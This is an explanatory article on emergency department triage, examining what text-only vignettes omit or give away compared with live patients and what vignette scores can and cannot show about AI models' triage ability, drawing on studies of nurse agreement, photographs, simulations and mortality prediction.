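# Text-only triage vignettes: what they leave out and what they can show about AI models

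## How triage is done and what a written case keeps of it

Triage is the quick sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, before anyone has diagnosed them. In most hospitals, a nurse does it near the entrance of the emergency department. The nurse gives each patient an acuity level, usually one of four or five urgency categories, which determines who gets care first. To test how well a person or an AI model does this, researchers usually provide a vignette, a short written description of a patient, and compare the answer with one they count as correct. Vignettes cost little, put nobody at risk and give every participant the same case, but they contain only what someone chose to write down.

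A triage nurse has more information than a written case contains, such as how the patient walks, the colour of their face, and what a daughter says while her father insists he is fine. How far a score on written cases supports a claim about decisions made with patients depends on how useful those cues are and whether the model would have them in practice.

### The encounter

Most triage assessments take two to five minutes, according to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), a training manual for triage nurses. The nurse begins before anyone speaks, by observing whether the patient looks sick, whether they are calm or distressed, and whether they move normally. Wayne Varndell, an emergency nurse consultant quoted in the manual, gathers information from "how they're walking, how they sit to stand, how they're talking". If the patient plainly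 needs help at once, the nurse stops the assessment and assigns a category immediately.

Otherwise the nurse asks an open question, such as why the patient has come in today, and then asks about onset, duration and accompanying symptoms. Relatives and paramedics fill in what the patient cannot say or does not know. The nurse then carries out the primary survey, a fixed sequence that covers airway, breathing, circulation, disability (mainly consciousness and pain) and environment (temperature and rashes). Much of this is still done by looking and listening. A patient who talks easily has an open airway, and the nurse judges the effort of breathing by watching the chest. Nurses take vital signs, such as pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature, when they need them to decide. They ask about the medicines, illnesses and allergies that bear on the complaint, and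 then assign the category based on the most urgent feature.

That category can change. The nurse watches the waiting room, repeats measurements and triages a patient again if the condition shifts or new information turns up. The nurse also has to decide who goes first when several people arrive together. Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025), in *Assessments Under Pressure*, interviewed eleven triage nurses in the United Kingdom. One described having to pick out the sickest people in a corridor full of patients who all needed observations. Gorick and colleagues also found that nurses move from structured towards intuitive assessment as they gain experience. Some of what an experienced nurse uses may therefore be hard for that nurse to list, and even harder for someone else to put into a written case.

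### The Emergency Severity Index

To turn an impression into a level, nurses use a triage scale. About 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets it out as four decision points that the nurse takes in order:

- **A.** Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or treatment for very low blood pressure? If yes, level 1.
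- **B.** Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress? If yes, level 2.
- **C.** How many different types of resource will the patient need before staff can decide on discharge, admission or transfer? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A blood test and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.
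- **D.** Are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the patient to a higher level.

Levels 3 to 5 of this algorithm depend on a forecast of what the hospital will do, which is not quite the same as urgency. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that does not. When a model is scored on the algorithm, a one-level error in this range may mean that it misjudged the patient or only the department's usual practice.

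Point B depends heavily on judgement. The nurse establishes severe pain from the patient's report "corroborated with clinical observation", so a pain score of 8 out of 10 is not enough by itself. A patient with an injured limb, intact circulation and a pain score of 10 can wait with ice and painkillers, but one with the same score from a kidney stone should not. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses were right at this decision point only about 43% of the time.

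Other five-level scales, such as the Australasian Triage Scale, Britain's Manchester Triage System and Canada's CTAS (Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale), tie each level to how long a patient can safely wait. The Australasian limits are immediate care, then 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. ESI sets no such times, and level 3 on one scale is not directly equivalent to level 3 on another.

### Errors, agreement and external validity

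Under-triage means assigning a less urgent level than the reference standard, the answer researchers count as correct, and over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. Under-triage endangers the patient, while over-triage endangers others in the queue because someone who could have waited goes ahead of them.

Agreement between raters needs more care than a simple percentage, because two people who guessed would sometimes agree as well. Kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

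κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two nurses agree on 70% of cases. If both spread their answers evenly over five levels, chance alone would produce 20% agreement, and kappa is 0.63. If both put six patients in ten at level 3 and spread the rest evenly, chance would produce 40%, and kappa falls to 0.50. The nurses agree equally often in both departments, but the mix of patients has changed the statistic. Weighted forms of kappa give partial credit for near misses, so a weighted figure and an unweighted one are not directly comparable.

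A set of vignettes can get its correct answers from agreement among raters, which kappa measures. Gerdtz (2024), in *Emergency Triage Education Kit, 2nd edition, scenario validation final report*, gave 237 written scenarios to experienced Australian triage nurses. Twenty-five nurses rated one half and 26 rated the other, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.46. Gerdtz then set aside the scenarios on which fewer than 70% of the nurses had chosen the same category. The remaining 132 had kappas of 0.61 and 0.65, and Gerdtz recommended them for assessing trainees.

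This is reasonable for an exam, which needs defensible answers. But experienced nurses disagreed on the other 105 scenarios, and patients like those still need triage. Agreement was especially low on psychological distress and disturbed behaviour, with kappas of 0.37 and 0.25 before the selection. A model that does well on the retained cases has therefore only been shown to do well on the clearer ones.

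A result's external validity is how far it holds for patients, settings and tasks outside the test. In *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues (2011) reviewed the evidence behind triage scales and found that most studies of agreement had used fictitious cases. This was one reason they doubted that the results carry over to real patients.

Even the usual figures for human accuracy come from written cases. The Emergency Nurses Association puts nurses' accuracy with ESI at 59%, citing two studies. *A review of triage accuracy and future direction* (Tam, Chung and Lou, 2018) describes both studies, which used written scenarios from ESI's handbook. The 59% is therefore a fair comparison for a model that answers the same scenarios, but a weaker guide to how accurately nurses triage patients in person.

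### How cues reach the clinician

A cue is any piece of information that bears on urgency. Sorting cues by how they reach the clinician helps in judging a written test, because putting a case in writing affects each kind differently.

Observed cues are the things a clinician sees, hears or smells without asking. Tschoellitsch, Krummenacker and colleagues tried to catalogue them at a hospital in Linz, Austria, in *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* (2023). A trained medical student watched 1,506 adults from when they entered the triage room until history taking began, and recorded how they walked, their posture, facial expression, skin colour, breathing, apparent mental state, odour, clothes and shoes, and whether they had brought a suitcase. About 42% walked in unassisted, 15% looked pale and 7% were visibly working to breathe. Together with the patient's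 age, the observations predicted moderately well who needed urgent attention. Hospital staff had drawn up the list from experience, and Tschoellitsch and colleagues think it highly likely that a first impression contains many more signs.

Companion reports are what a parent, relative, friend or carer says about the patient. A companion knows what the patient is usually like, which the nurse cannot see. The Department of Health and Aged Care tells nurses that parents of chronically ill children are very perceptive about signs of illness in their own child. In Linz, a companion came with a quarter of patients and gave the first account for about one in ten of all patients. Ambulance staff gave it for another third, so the first account came from someone other than the patient in roughly 43% of arrivals.

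Elicited cues are those a nurse learns by asking the right question. A patient may not think a new medicine or a change in their stools is worth mentioning, so the nurse has to ask about it.

Measurements such as pulse, oxygen saturation or blood sugar can overturn a first impression. The Emergency Nurses Association gives the example of an alert older patient who complains of dizziness and has a heart rate of 32. That patient is level 1 however well they look. But a patient with a life-threatening condition may also have normal vital signs, which Farrohknia and colleagues give as a reason to listen to what patients and companions report.

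Finally, some cues are changes over time. A pulse of 96 is a bad sign if it was 75 half an hour ago and a good one if it was 130. A single look at the patient can't show that change, and neither can a vignette that describes a single moment.

### Leaving a cue out, or handing it over in words

When an author turns a patient into text, leaving out an observed cue removes evidence, while including it changes the task because someone has already done part of it. To write "looks pale", someone had to notice the patient's face among everything else in the room, judge it paler than it should be, decide that this mattered and find a word for it. A reader who is given this transcribed cue doesn't have to do any of those steps.

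The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Triage scenarios* (2024) include a man with a history of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone). The text gives his breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and a pain score of 8 out of 10, and adds that "His skin is cool and clammy." The Australasian scale lists clammy or mottled skin among the signs of circulatory compromise that put a patient in category 2, so anyone who knows the scale can match the two phrases. At the desk, a nurse would have to look at the man or touch him, and decide whether his skin was clammy from shock or from a brisk walk on a warm day. Language models could be expected to be able to match text to criteria, but that is only part of what the nurse does.

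A vignette's omissions are also ambiguous. If it does not mention how the patient walked, the reader cannot tell whether the gait was normal or nobody looked, whereas a nurse can watch the patient walk to the desk. The details that do appear are also hints, since authors rarely mention shoes or suitcases unless they matter to the answer.

A model that reads hospital notes about real patients also receives what a nurse has already noticed and named. For example, the sample triage note in the Department of Health and Aged Care's manual contains the entry "pale and clammy HR 110".

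### One invented patient, twice

In an invented example, a 71-year-old man is driven to hospital by his daughter. He comes in on her arm, stops once on the way to the desk and lowers himself into the chair. His face is pale and his forehead is damp. He says he has been a bit tired and dizzy for two days and that coming here was her idea. She says he was digging the garden on Sunday but could not manage the stairs this morning.

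The nurse asks about medicines. He names six, including apixaban, which hinders clotting, and bisoprolol, a beta blocker that slows the heart. The nurse therefore asks about his stools. They have been black since yesterday, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut, but he had blamed something he ate. His heart rate is 88, his blood pressure 108/64, his breathing rate 20 and his oxygen saturation 96%. None of these figures crosses an ESI cut-off. But a beta blocker can keep a pulse from racing, and the nurse assigns level 2. No bed is free. Twenty minutes later the nurse sees him slumped and grey, measures a blood pressure of 82/50 and moves him to level 1.

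Here is the same man as a vignette: "A 71-year-old man presents with two days of fatigue and dizziness. He has had black stools since yesterday. He takes apixaban and bisoprolol. He looks pale. Heart rate 88, blood pressure 108/64, breathing rate 20, oxygen saturation 96%. Which ESI level?"

| Cue | At the desk | In the vignette | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | Leans on his daughter, stops once | Absent | Lost |
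| Skin | Pale face and damp forehead, if the nurse notices | "He looks pale" | Pallor given away, sweat lost |
| Daughter's account | Digging on Sunday, defeated by the stairs today | Absent | Lost |
| Black stools | Come out only after the right question | Stated | Given away |
| Medicines | Two that matter among six | Only the two that matter | Given away |
| Vital signs | The nurse takes them and reads them against the beta blocker | Numbers stated | Measurement given away, interpretation left to the reader |
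| Course | Worse after twenty minutes | A single moment | Lost |

A model that answers "level 2" has connected the black stools with the apixaban and perhaps not been misled by the reassuring pulse. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model would have asked about the stools. A model that answers "level 3" has made a mistake on the text, though it might have answered "level 2" if the case had mentioned the stairs.

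Small edits change the vignette's difficulty a lot. Removing the sentences on stools and pallor makes it much harder than the encounter, while adding the daughter's remark probably makes it easier than the encounter. The distortion has no fixed direction, so nobody can correct a vignette score simply by lowering or raising it.

### The score and the quantity of interest

A little notation keeps the problems apart. Let f be the model and let a(·,·) be 1 when its answer matches the correct level and 0 when it does not. A vignette test reports

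S = (1/n) Σᵢ a( f(vᵢ), rᵢ )

which is an average over n vignettes, where vᵢ is the text of vignette i and rᵢ is its reference answer. What a hospital or a member of the public wants to know is closer to

Q = (1/N) Σⱼ a( f(xⱼ), tⱼ )

which is an average over the N patients on whom people would use the model. Here xⱼ is everything that reaches the model about patient j, and tⱼ is the level that patient really needed. (One could also let a penalise under-triage more heavily than over-triage.) S and Q can differ for four reasons.

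The vignettes, indexed by i, and the patients, indexed by j, differ in case mix, meaning how common each complaint and each acuity level is. Gerdtz wanted enough scenarios in every triage category, as a test designer should, but patients are not spread evenly across the categories. In Linz, only 18% fell into the two most urgent Manchester categories. A model that triages 90% of urgent patients and 60% of the others correctly would score 75% on a test set that is half urgent, but about 65% on the Linz mix.

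A written case can contain less information than a clinician gets at real triage, because its author left some cues out, or more, because the author noticed and named others that the clinician would have to spot unaided.

Written cases differ from real use in how much interaction they allow. Each vᵢ is fixed before the test begins, and Tam and colleagues list participants' inability to get further information or cues as a limitation of written scenarios. In use, xⱼ develops through an exchange and depends on what the model asks, what the user thinks to mention and how well each understands the other. A person then has to decide whether to follow the model's answer, so even Q leaves out that decision and what happens to the patient.

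Studies use different reference standards because nobody observes tⱼ directly, and rᵢ is a stand-in for it. Researchers can use an expert panel's label, the level a nurse assigned on the day, or a later outcome such as admission or death. A panel that reads the vignette is missing the same cues as the model, and the nurse may have been wrong. Outcomes look more objective, but Farrohknia and colleagues caution that admission and death can also depend on events after triage. For example, someone who arrives unresponsive from low blood sugar is ESI level 1 but may go home from the emergency department once treated. If admission were the standard, the correct level 1 assignment would count as over-triage.

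### At home and in hospital

Whether a missing cue counts against a test depends on where people will use the model. A person who types symptoms into a chatbot at home sends it only words. The chatbot cannot see how the person walks, so a vignette that leaves out gait matches real use in that respect. The same is true of ChatGPT Health, which researchers tested on vignettes in 2026, when people use it by text. Telephone triage is the nearest human equivalent. The Department of Health and Aged Care warns that a nurse on the phone cannot see the patient or collect physiological data. The nurse can, however, hear a caller struggling to breathe.

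For home use, a vignette is more likely to contain too much than too little. The invented man of 71, typing for himself, might write only that he has been tired and dizzy for two days. He may not own a blood pressure monitor, he cannot easily judge his own colour, and he thinks his dinner caused the black stools. A test that clearly states his blood pressure, his colour and the black stools shows what the chatbot could do with a very good informant.

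A text-only test of a hospital triage aid is flawed if it omits the patient's gait. The nurse has seen the patient walk in, perhaps leaning on his daughter's arm, and will use that observation even if nobody gives it to the model. The test therefore leaves out evidence the department already has, and it cannot show whether the model's suggestion would improve or worsen the nurse's decision.

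## Nurses rating written cases, photographs and live patients

If gait, skin colour and a daughter's remark matter at triage, nurses' ratings should change when that information is missing. Researchers have tested this by comparing nurses' ratings of live patients, actors, photographs, hospital records or plain text. People use the results to support three separate claims: that raters agree with each other, that raters give the expected answer, and that a clinician's answer on paper predicts what they would do with a patient. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, and most of the studies measure only agreement.

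### The same scales on paper and at the desk

Most published studies of triage agreement had used paper cases, so Worster, Sardo and colleagues (2007), in *Triage Tool Inter-rater Reliability*, tested whether live cases would give significantly different figures. Later researchers interpret the result differently. Lam, Kwok and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, cite it as showing that agreement can be quite different in the two formats. Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi (2015), in *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, cite it as showing that written scenarios are an acceptable alternative. Brown, Clarke and Spence (2015), in *Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale*, cite it to support treating paper cases as a "suitable estimate" of live agreement.

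Both readings could be fair, since two kappas can differ and still be close enough for some purposes. But each citation also suits the study it appears in, because Lam and colleagues used live patients and the other two teams used paper cases.

A Swedish study of obstetric triage is more informative because it compared ratings of the same patients live and on paper. In *An interrater reliability study on the Gothenburg obstetric triage system*, Lindroos, Elden and colleagues (2021) turned 30 real cases into paper cases, using the form the triage midwife had filled in at the time. Six midwives and seven emergency nurses without obstetric experience rated them. A panel of two midwives and two obstetricians decided the correct level for each case without knowing the original midwife's rating. The original live ratings agreed best with the panel, with a weighted kappa of 0.93. The paper ratings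 averaged 0.88 for the midwives and 0.83 for the nurses.

The midwives are the fair comparison, and the gap of 0.05 is small. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the live figure runs from 0.86 to 0.97, which includes the midwives' figure on paper. The paper versions also contained what the first midwife had noticed and written down, such as bleeding. The gap therefore reflects what is lost after an experienced person has put the case into words. A vignette that left those findings out might do much worse.

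The raters both over-triaged and under-triaged cases with bleeding or abdominal pain. They told Lindroos and colleagues afterwards that in the clinic they could have judged how much blood there was and how bad the pain was. Other errors involved information that the text did include. The raters under-triaged cases in the two most urgent levels 49 times, and in 21 of these they had not reacted to abnormal vital signs. High blood pressure was overlooked mostly by the general nurses, and a fast pulse by the midwives.

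Other live studies have found much worse agreement. According to Medical Xpress' *Triage decisions differ for paramedics and physicians* (2012), Fatih Ozan Kahveci and colleagues compared triage decisions by paramedics and emergency residents for 731 patients at a Turkish teaching hospital. The two groups agreed on 47% of patients with a three-level scale and 45% with the five-level Australasian scale, which the researchers described as lower than agreement on paper scenarios. *Interobserver agreement in emergency department triage* reports a kappa of 0.30 between certified triage nurses who saw 201 patients in person. Telling the nurses the vital signs did not improve agreement (0.25), although their scale was a poor fit because it was designed for telephone use.

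Agreement varies just as much in studies of written cases. Brown and colleagues gave 18 nurses 20 mental health scenarios and found a kappa of 0.31. Alquraini and colleagues had ten nurses rate 160 cases summarised from real visits, and found a kappa of 0.63 between senior and junior nurses, or 0.77 when weighted. The scale, the raters and the kind of complaint evidently matter a great deal, so comparing one team's kappa for live patients with another team's kappa for written cases shows little about the effect of format.

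Using live patients could raise or lower agreement between nurses. A live patient gives them more evidence, which should bring their ratings closer together. But if each nurse interviews the patient separately, they ask different questions and may hear different answers, and the patient's condition can change between interviews. Lam and colleagues avoided this at a hospital in Hong Kong by putting three nurses in the room at once. The duty nurse did the triage while the other two watched, with instructions not to ask questions or give hints. The duty nurse agreed with one observer at a kappa of 0.76 and with the other at 0.81. These are good figures for how similarly nurses judge the same interview, but they don't measure differences in how nurses conduct interviews.

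A vignette also leaves those differences out, because every rater reads the same words. Raters can still disagree badly. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, a 2026 study of a triage scale for use before patients reach hospital, raters between them assigned all four possible levels to nine of the 30 vignettes.

### Adding a photograph

The usual evidence that seeing the patient helps is an Australian study, *The Australasian Triage Scale* (Considine, LeVasseur and Villanueva, 2004), in which more than 160 emergency nurses rated 28 scenarios. Half were text on paper, and half were text on a computer with still photographs. Each half had seven adults and seven children.

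| | Text on paper | Text and photographs on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected decisions | 55.4% | 66.2% |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Tau-b | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Lam and colleagues cite this as showing that the photographs improved agreement, but Considine and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the photographs had produced the higher rate of expected decisions. They were right to be careful, because the nurses also used a computer instead of paper and rated different patients.

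The bigger problem is that the two sets described different patients. A gap of 10.8 percentage points across 14 scenarios equals about one and a half scenarios. Suppose the two sets were equally hard except for two cases in each, which 90% of nurses got right in the computer set and 15% in the paper set. That difference alone would produce a gap of 10.7 points, even if the photographs had no effect. Recruiting more nurses would not fix this, because the number of cases would still be small.

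Tau-b, which measures how far two sets of ratings put cases in the same order, was nearly the same in both formats. So the nurses ranked the patients about equally well in both, and the difference was mostly in whether they chose the exact category. This difference matters less to a patient than it might seem from the kappas, at least where the main job is deciding the order in which patients are seen.

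A cleaner experiment would show every nurse the text on the same screen and randomly decide which nurses also see the photograph for a given case. Better still, it would add a third version that replaces the photograph with a sentence such as "he looks pale", so that nurses don't have to notice the pallor themselves. If nurses did equally well with the photograph and the sentence, noticing the cue would be easy, and written cases would lose little by stating it. If they did better with the sentence, results from a written case that mentions pallor would overstate its readers' ability.

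A model that gave the expected answer on 60% of cases would score higher than the nurses did on Considine's paper set but lower than they did on the computer set. Whatever caused the gap, a claim that a model is "better than nurses" means little unless readers know which cases the nurses rated and in what form.

### One scale and three formats in Chengdu

In *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) tested a four-level triage scale for children at a hospital in Chengdu, China. First, two experienced nurses triaged 20 scripted cases in which one expert played the child and another played a relative. Then five nurses and a team of experts independently triaged 252 children who came to the emergency department during one week. Finally, an expert and the two nurses from the scripted cases rated 20,540 records, which contained age,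 sex, complaint, medical history and vital signs. At first sight, the results strongly favour the live format.

| Stage | Cases | Share at level 4, the least urgent | Agreement with experts | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted cases, acted | 20 | 15% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Live patients | 252 | 94% | 97.6% | 0.82 |
| Records | 20,540 | 83–85% | 88.0% and 92.3% | 0.63 and 0.73 |

The third column explains most of the difference between the acted and live stages. The experts put 237 of the 252 live patients at level 4 and none at level 1. A nurse who assigned every child to level 4 would have agreed with the experts 94% of the time.

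One can check this by taking the nurses' accuracy on the acted cases and applying it to the live mix. On the acted cases they were right in 70% of judgements at level 2, 83% at level 3 and 100% at level 4. With five live patients at level 2, ten at level 3 and 237 at level 4, that would give

(5 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.83 + 237 × 1.00) / 252 ≈ 98.7%

which is slightly higher than the 97.6% they actually achieved. The level 4 figure rests on only six judgements, so the exact number deserves little trust. But the jump from 80% to 97.6% needs no contribution from real children's faces, voices or parents. Case mix is enough. Kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement, and the live kappa is still higher, but with so few urgent patients it depends on a handful of decisions. Its confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.96 and that of the acted cases from 0.54 to 0.91.

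The live stage also could not measure under-triage at level 1, the error that matters most, because no child in that week's sample was at level 1. In the acted cases, nurses made this error in a quarter of their level 1 judgements. Lam and colleagues had the same problem in Hong Kong, where 129 of 151 patients were in the least urgent category and none were in the most urgent. One patient with shock did arrive, but declined to take part. Live studies will tend to miss such patients, since researchers have to recruit them and often obtain consent, and can't reasonably delay treatment for a person in shock. With written vignettes, a test designer can include as many level 1 cases as the test needs.

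Any two of the three raters agreed on about 90% of the 20,540 records, but one rater put 605 children at level 1, while the others put 100 and 91 there. Because most patients were at level 4, disagreement about hundreds of possible emergencies barely lowers the overall agreement rate. The raters may have disagreed partly because they had only text and numbers, but Zhao and colleagues did not have the same children rated live, so there is no way to tell.

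### Entry and appearance in a virtual emergency department

A computer simulation can include some of what a vignette leaves out while still giving every nurse the same patients. In *A preliminary study of a novel emergency department nursing triage simulation*, Dubovsky, Antonius and colleagues (2017) built a three-dimensional copy of a hospital's emergency department, with a waiting room and two triage rooms. Each virtual patient arrived on foot, by wheelchair or on a trolley, and looked normal, pale or flushed, or had blood on the face or arms. The nurse moved a figure through the department, chose whom to call in, selected questions from a list and took vital signs. New patients kept arriving while the nurse worked.

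How patients look and arrive does not always match how urgent their diagnosis is. A 55-year-old man with a heart emergency, whose chest pain spreads to his left arm, walks in looking flushed. A 46-year-old woman with a spreading allergic rash arrives in a wheelchair and looks normal. A nurse who sorted patients only by how they arrived would wrongly put the woman ahead of the man, so the simulation at least requires nurses to weigh what they see against what they learn.

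Ten experienced nurses tried it, and eight said that it reflected their real work. They rated its mental workload about the same as an average day's and found it less tiring physically. They complained most about having to communicate in writing. They took nearly eight minutes per patient on average, well above the two to five minutes that the Australian training manual gives for triage.

Dubovsky and colleagues regard the simulation as a reasonably accurate proxy for triage, but their evidence is mostly about how it felt. They did not compare the same nurses' decisions in the simulation and in the department, or vary one cue at a time, although the software seems well suited to that. For example, the man with chest pain could have the same answers and vital signs for every nurse, but walk in for half of them and arrive by wheelchair for the rest. Comparing how many nurses in each group changed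 his place in the queue would show how much the cue affected their decisions. Considine and colleagues could not separate that effect from everything else.

### Agreement and the expected answer

Nurses can agree with one another even when they are all wrong or the answer key is wrong. Brown and colleagues had a panel of experts set the correct level for each scenario. In one scenario, the panel chose level 4, but 14 of the 18 nurses chose level 3. That scenario would score high on agreement among the nurses but low on accuracy. Brown and colleagues concede that the text may have described a level 3 patient.

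The Hong Kong study has a more worrying example. The duty nurses gave the least urgent category to 7 of the 22 patients considered urgent by the senior nurse, whose rating served as the standard. The kappa between the duty nurse and the senior nurse was still 0.76, because many of the patients were easy to rate. The standard was also one person's judgement, and that person had helped refine the scale and had trained the nurses in it.

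*FRENCH versus ESI*, a comparison of two triage scales, argues for written cases mainly on the grounds that they can have an intended answer. A real patient does not come with a correct triage level, so a live study can usually show only whether raters agree. Scenarios from a scale's own designers do have an intended level, and a researcher can count how often people reach it. Aubrion, Clanet and Macrez (2023), in *Comparison between two triage scales requires testing users*, defend the same choice because consistency between observers does not show whether the response is correct.

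That is a good reason to use vignettes, but whoever writes the answer key still faces the same difficulty. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *ETEK scenario development and validation methods* (2024) describes a sensible precaution used in developing scenarios for the national training kit. Raters had to say whether each scenario gave them enough information to choose a category, and list the three things in it that had influenced them most. Asking about information can reveal scenarios that don't give enough detail to settle the category, a flaw that an accuracy score alone would record as the rater's mistake. It is less likely to reveal a scenario that seems complete but would have had a different answer if the nurse had seen the patient stand up.

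### From an answer on paper to conduct

The best evidence that vignettes can predict conduct comes from general medicine. In *Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction* (2000), John Peabody and colleagues compared three ways of measuring doctors' care. Actors with scripted complaints visited the doctors unannounced, the doctors answered vignettes of the same cases, and researchers scored the charts. The doctors scored about 76% with the actors, 71% on the vignettes and 66% by their charts, measured against a list of things a good doctor should do. A larger study by Peabody's group, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004), covered 116 doctors and found scores of 73%, 68% and 63%, in the same order.

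In both studies, vignette scores were within about five points of scores from the visits, and closer than scores from the charts, which miss anything a doctor does without writing it down. This supports the use of written cases like Peabody's, which were open-ended and came in stages. Doctors had to write down what they would ask and examine before receiving the findings, so they learned of black stools, for example, only after they had had the chance to ask about them. Most triage vignettes put everything in one paragraph and ask for a number. The visits had limits too, since an actor can complain of back pain convincingly but can't turn grey or produce a pulse of 32. A close match between averages also does not show that vignette scores predicted which individual doctors would do well.

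*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India* (2015), by Manoj Mohanan and colleagues, reports a far larger gap. The researchers gave vignettes to health care providers in Bihar, most of whom had no medical degree, and also sent them actors who described a sick child at home. Many more providers recommended oral rehydration salts for diarrhoea in the vignette than offered them to the actor, so providers often knew the right treatment but gave something else.

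In the American studies the doctors did a little better in the visits than on paper, and in Bihar the providers did much worse. Vignette scores seem to reflect what people do in practice when they have the training, time and incentive to apply what they know, and to overestimate it when they don't. Triage nurses are well trained, but they work in crowded departments, and Alquraini and colleagues mention that staff in theirs often questioned nurses about the levels they had assigned, which put pressure on the decision. A nurse rating a booklet of scenarios in a quiet room faces neither the crowding nor the questioning.

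Nurses who rate live patients in a study are also not working under ordinary conditions. The nurses in Chengdu had just completed two rounds of training, and experts were rating the same children. In Hong Kong, two colleagues, including the duty nurse's manager, watched her work. Peabody and Mohanan avoided this problem by sending patients whom the clinicians could not distinguish from their other patients.

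## Appearance and walking as predictors of death

Comparing nurses' ratings across formats can show that seeing a patient changes a judgement, but not that it improves one. To test for improvement, researchers need an outcome to check the judgement against, and many have used death, which hospitals and national registers record reliably. They ask someone to glance at each patient on arrival, or to note whether the patient can walk, and then look up who was still alive a month later. Appearance and the ability to walk both predict death, in some studies better than a formal triage scale does. It is harder to work out how much they matter for a written test, because most vignettes already state the patient's age, complaint and vital signs, and a cue that repeats those adds little.

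### Eyeball triage in Denmark

From September to December 2013, nearly every adult who came to a hospital emergency department in North Zealand, Denmark, with more than a minor injury or complaint received two triage levels. A nurse assigned the first using Danish Emergency Process Triage, a formal system that runs from red (most urgent) through orange and yellow to green. The nurse found one colour for vital signs and one for the presenting complaint, and the more urgent colour became the triage level. Nurses could raise that level by one if they thought the patient needed it, but nobody could lower it until a doctor had seen the patient.

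Straight afterwards, a phlebotomist, who normally takes blood samples, looked quickly at the patient, asked about the main complaint if possible and picked a colour. Twenty people did this, ten of them medical students with phlebotomy jobs. They had no experience with formal triage, and they didn't know which colour the nurse had picked or that the researchers would compare their choices with deaths. Iversen, Forberg and colleagues called this method "eyeball triage" in *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* (2015).

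Of 6,383 visits, 6,290 had both ratings. The patient died within 48 hours in 58 cases and within 30 days in 263. The table gives a hazard ratio for each colour, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The hazard ratio is the death rate in that group divided by the rate in the green group.

| | Formal triage by nurses | Eyeball triage by phlebotomists |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours, yellow | 0.9 (0.4–1.9) | 4.2 (1.2–14.6) |
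| 48 hours, orange | 2.2 (1.1–4.4) | 17.1 (5.1–57.1) |
| 48 hours, red | 30.9 (12.3–77.4) | 128.7 (37.9–436.8) |
| 30 days, yellow | 1.7 (1.2–2.4) | 2.4 (1.6–3.5) |
| 30 days, orange | 2.6 (1.8–3.6) | 7.6 (5.1–11.2) |
| 30 days, red | 19.1 (10.4–35.2) | 27.1 (16.9–43.5) |

The 48-hour ratios are very large but very uncertain. The phlebotomists' green group probably contained only a handful of early deaths, and a few more would have cut all three of their ratios sharply.

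The area under the curve (AUC) is a steadier comparison. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died was rated as more urgent than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For death within 30 days, Iversen and colleagues found an AUC of 0.73 for the phlebotomists and 0.62 for the nurses, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

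Orange and red can also be treated as a warning of death. Sensitivity is then the share of patients who died whom the rater had put in orange or red, and specificity is the share of survivors whom the rater had put in green or yellow. Iversen and colleagues report that 97.6% of the phlebotomists' green and yellow patients survived, against 96.8% of the nurses'. Combining those figures with the number of patients in each colour gives a sensitivity of about 53% for the phlebotomists and 45% for the nurses, and a specificity of about 83% for the phlebotomists and 73% for the nurses. The phlebotomists put fewer patients in orange or red than the nurses did (1,134 against 1,742) and identified more of those who died, but they still missed nearly half.

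The phlebotomists and nurses hardly agreed about individual patients. Kappa was 0.05, or 0.10 when weighted. An unweighted kappa of 0.05 means that they chose the same colour for about 38% of patients, compared with the 34% expected by chance given how often each group used each colour. The phlebotomists were evidently not just making the nurses' decision less precisely. Some of the disagreement may be noise, which can't be estimated because no two phlebotomists rated the same patient. But the phlebotomists' ratings predicted death, which noise alone would not do, so they must have contained information that the formal levels lacked.

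### Death as a yardstick for triage

Iversen and colleagues argue that the result calls systematic triage into question, because if people who take blood samples can do better at a glance, hospitals may be wasting nurses' time on flow charts. There are several reasons to be more cautious.

The comparison was biased against the nurses' levels, because staff treated patients according to those levels and ignored the phlebotomists'. Suppose nurses mark 200 patients orange, and 20 of them would die if they had to wait. If prompt treatment saves ten, the other ten die, and the group looks half as dangerous as it was. Triage therefore appears to predict deaths less well when it prevents more of them. Prompt treatment also saves some patients whom the phlebotomists marked as urgent, but the two groups of staff chose such different patients that the effect mostly lowers the nurses' apparent accuracy.

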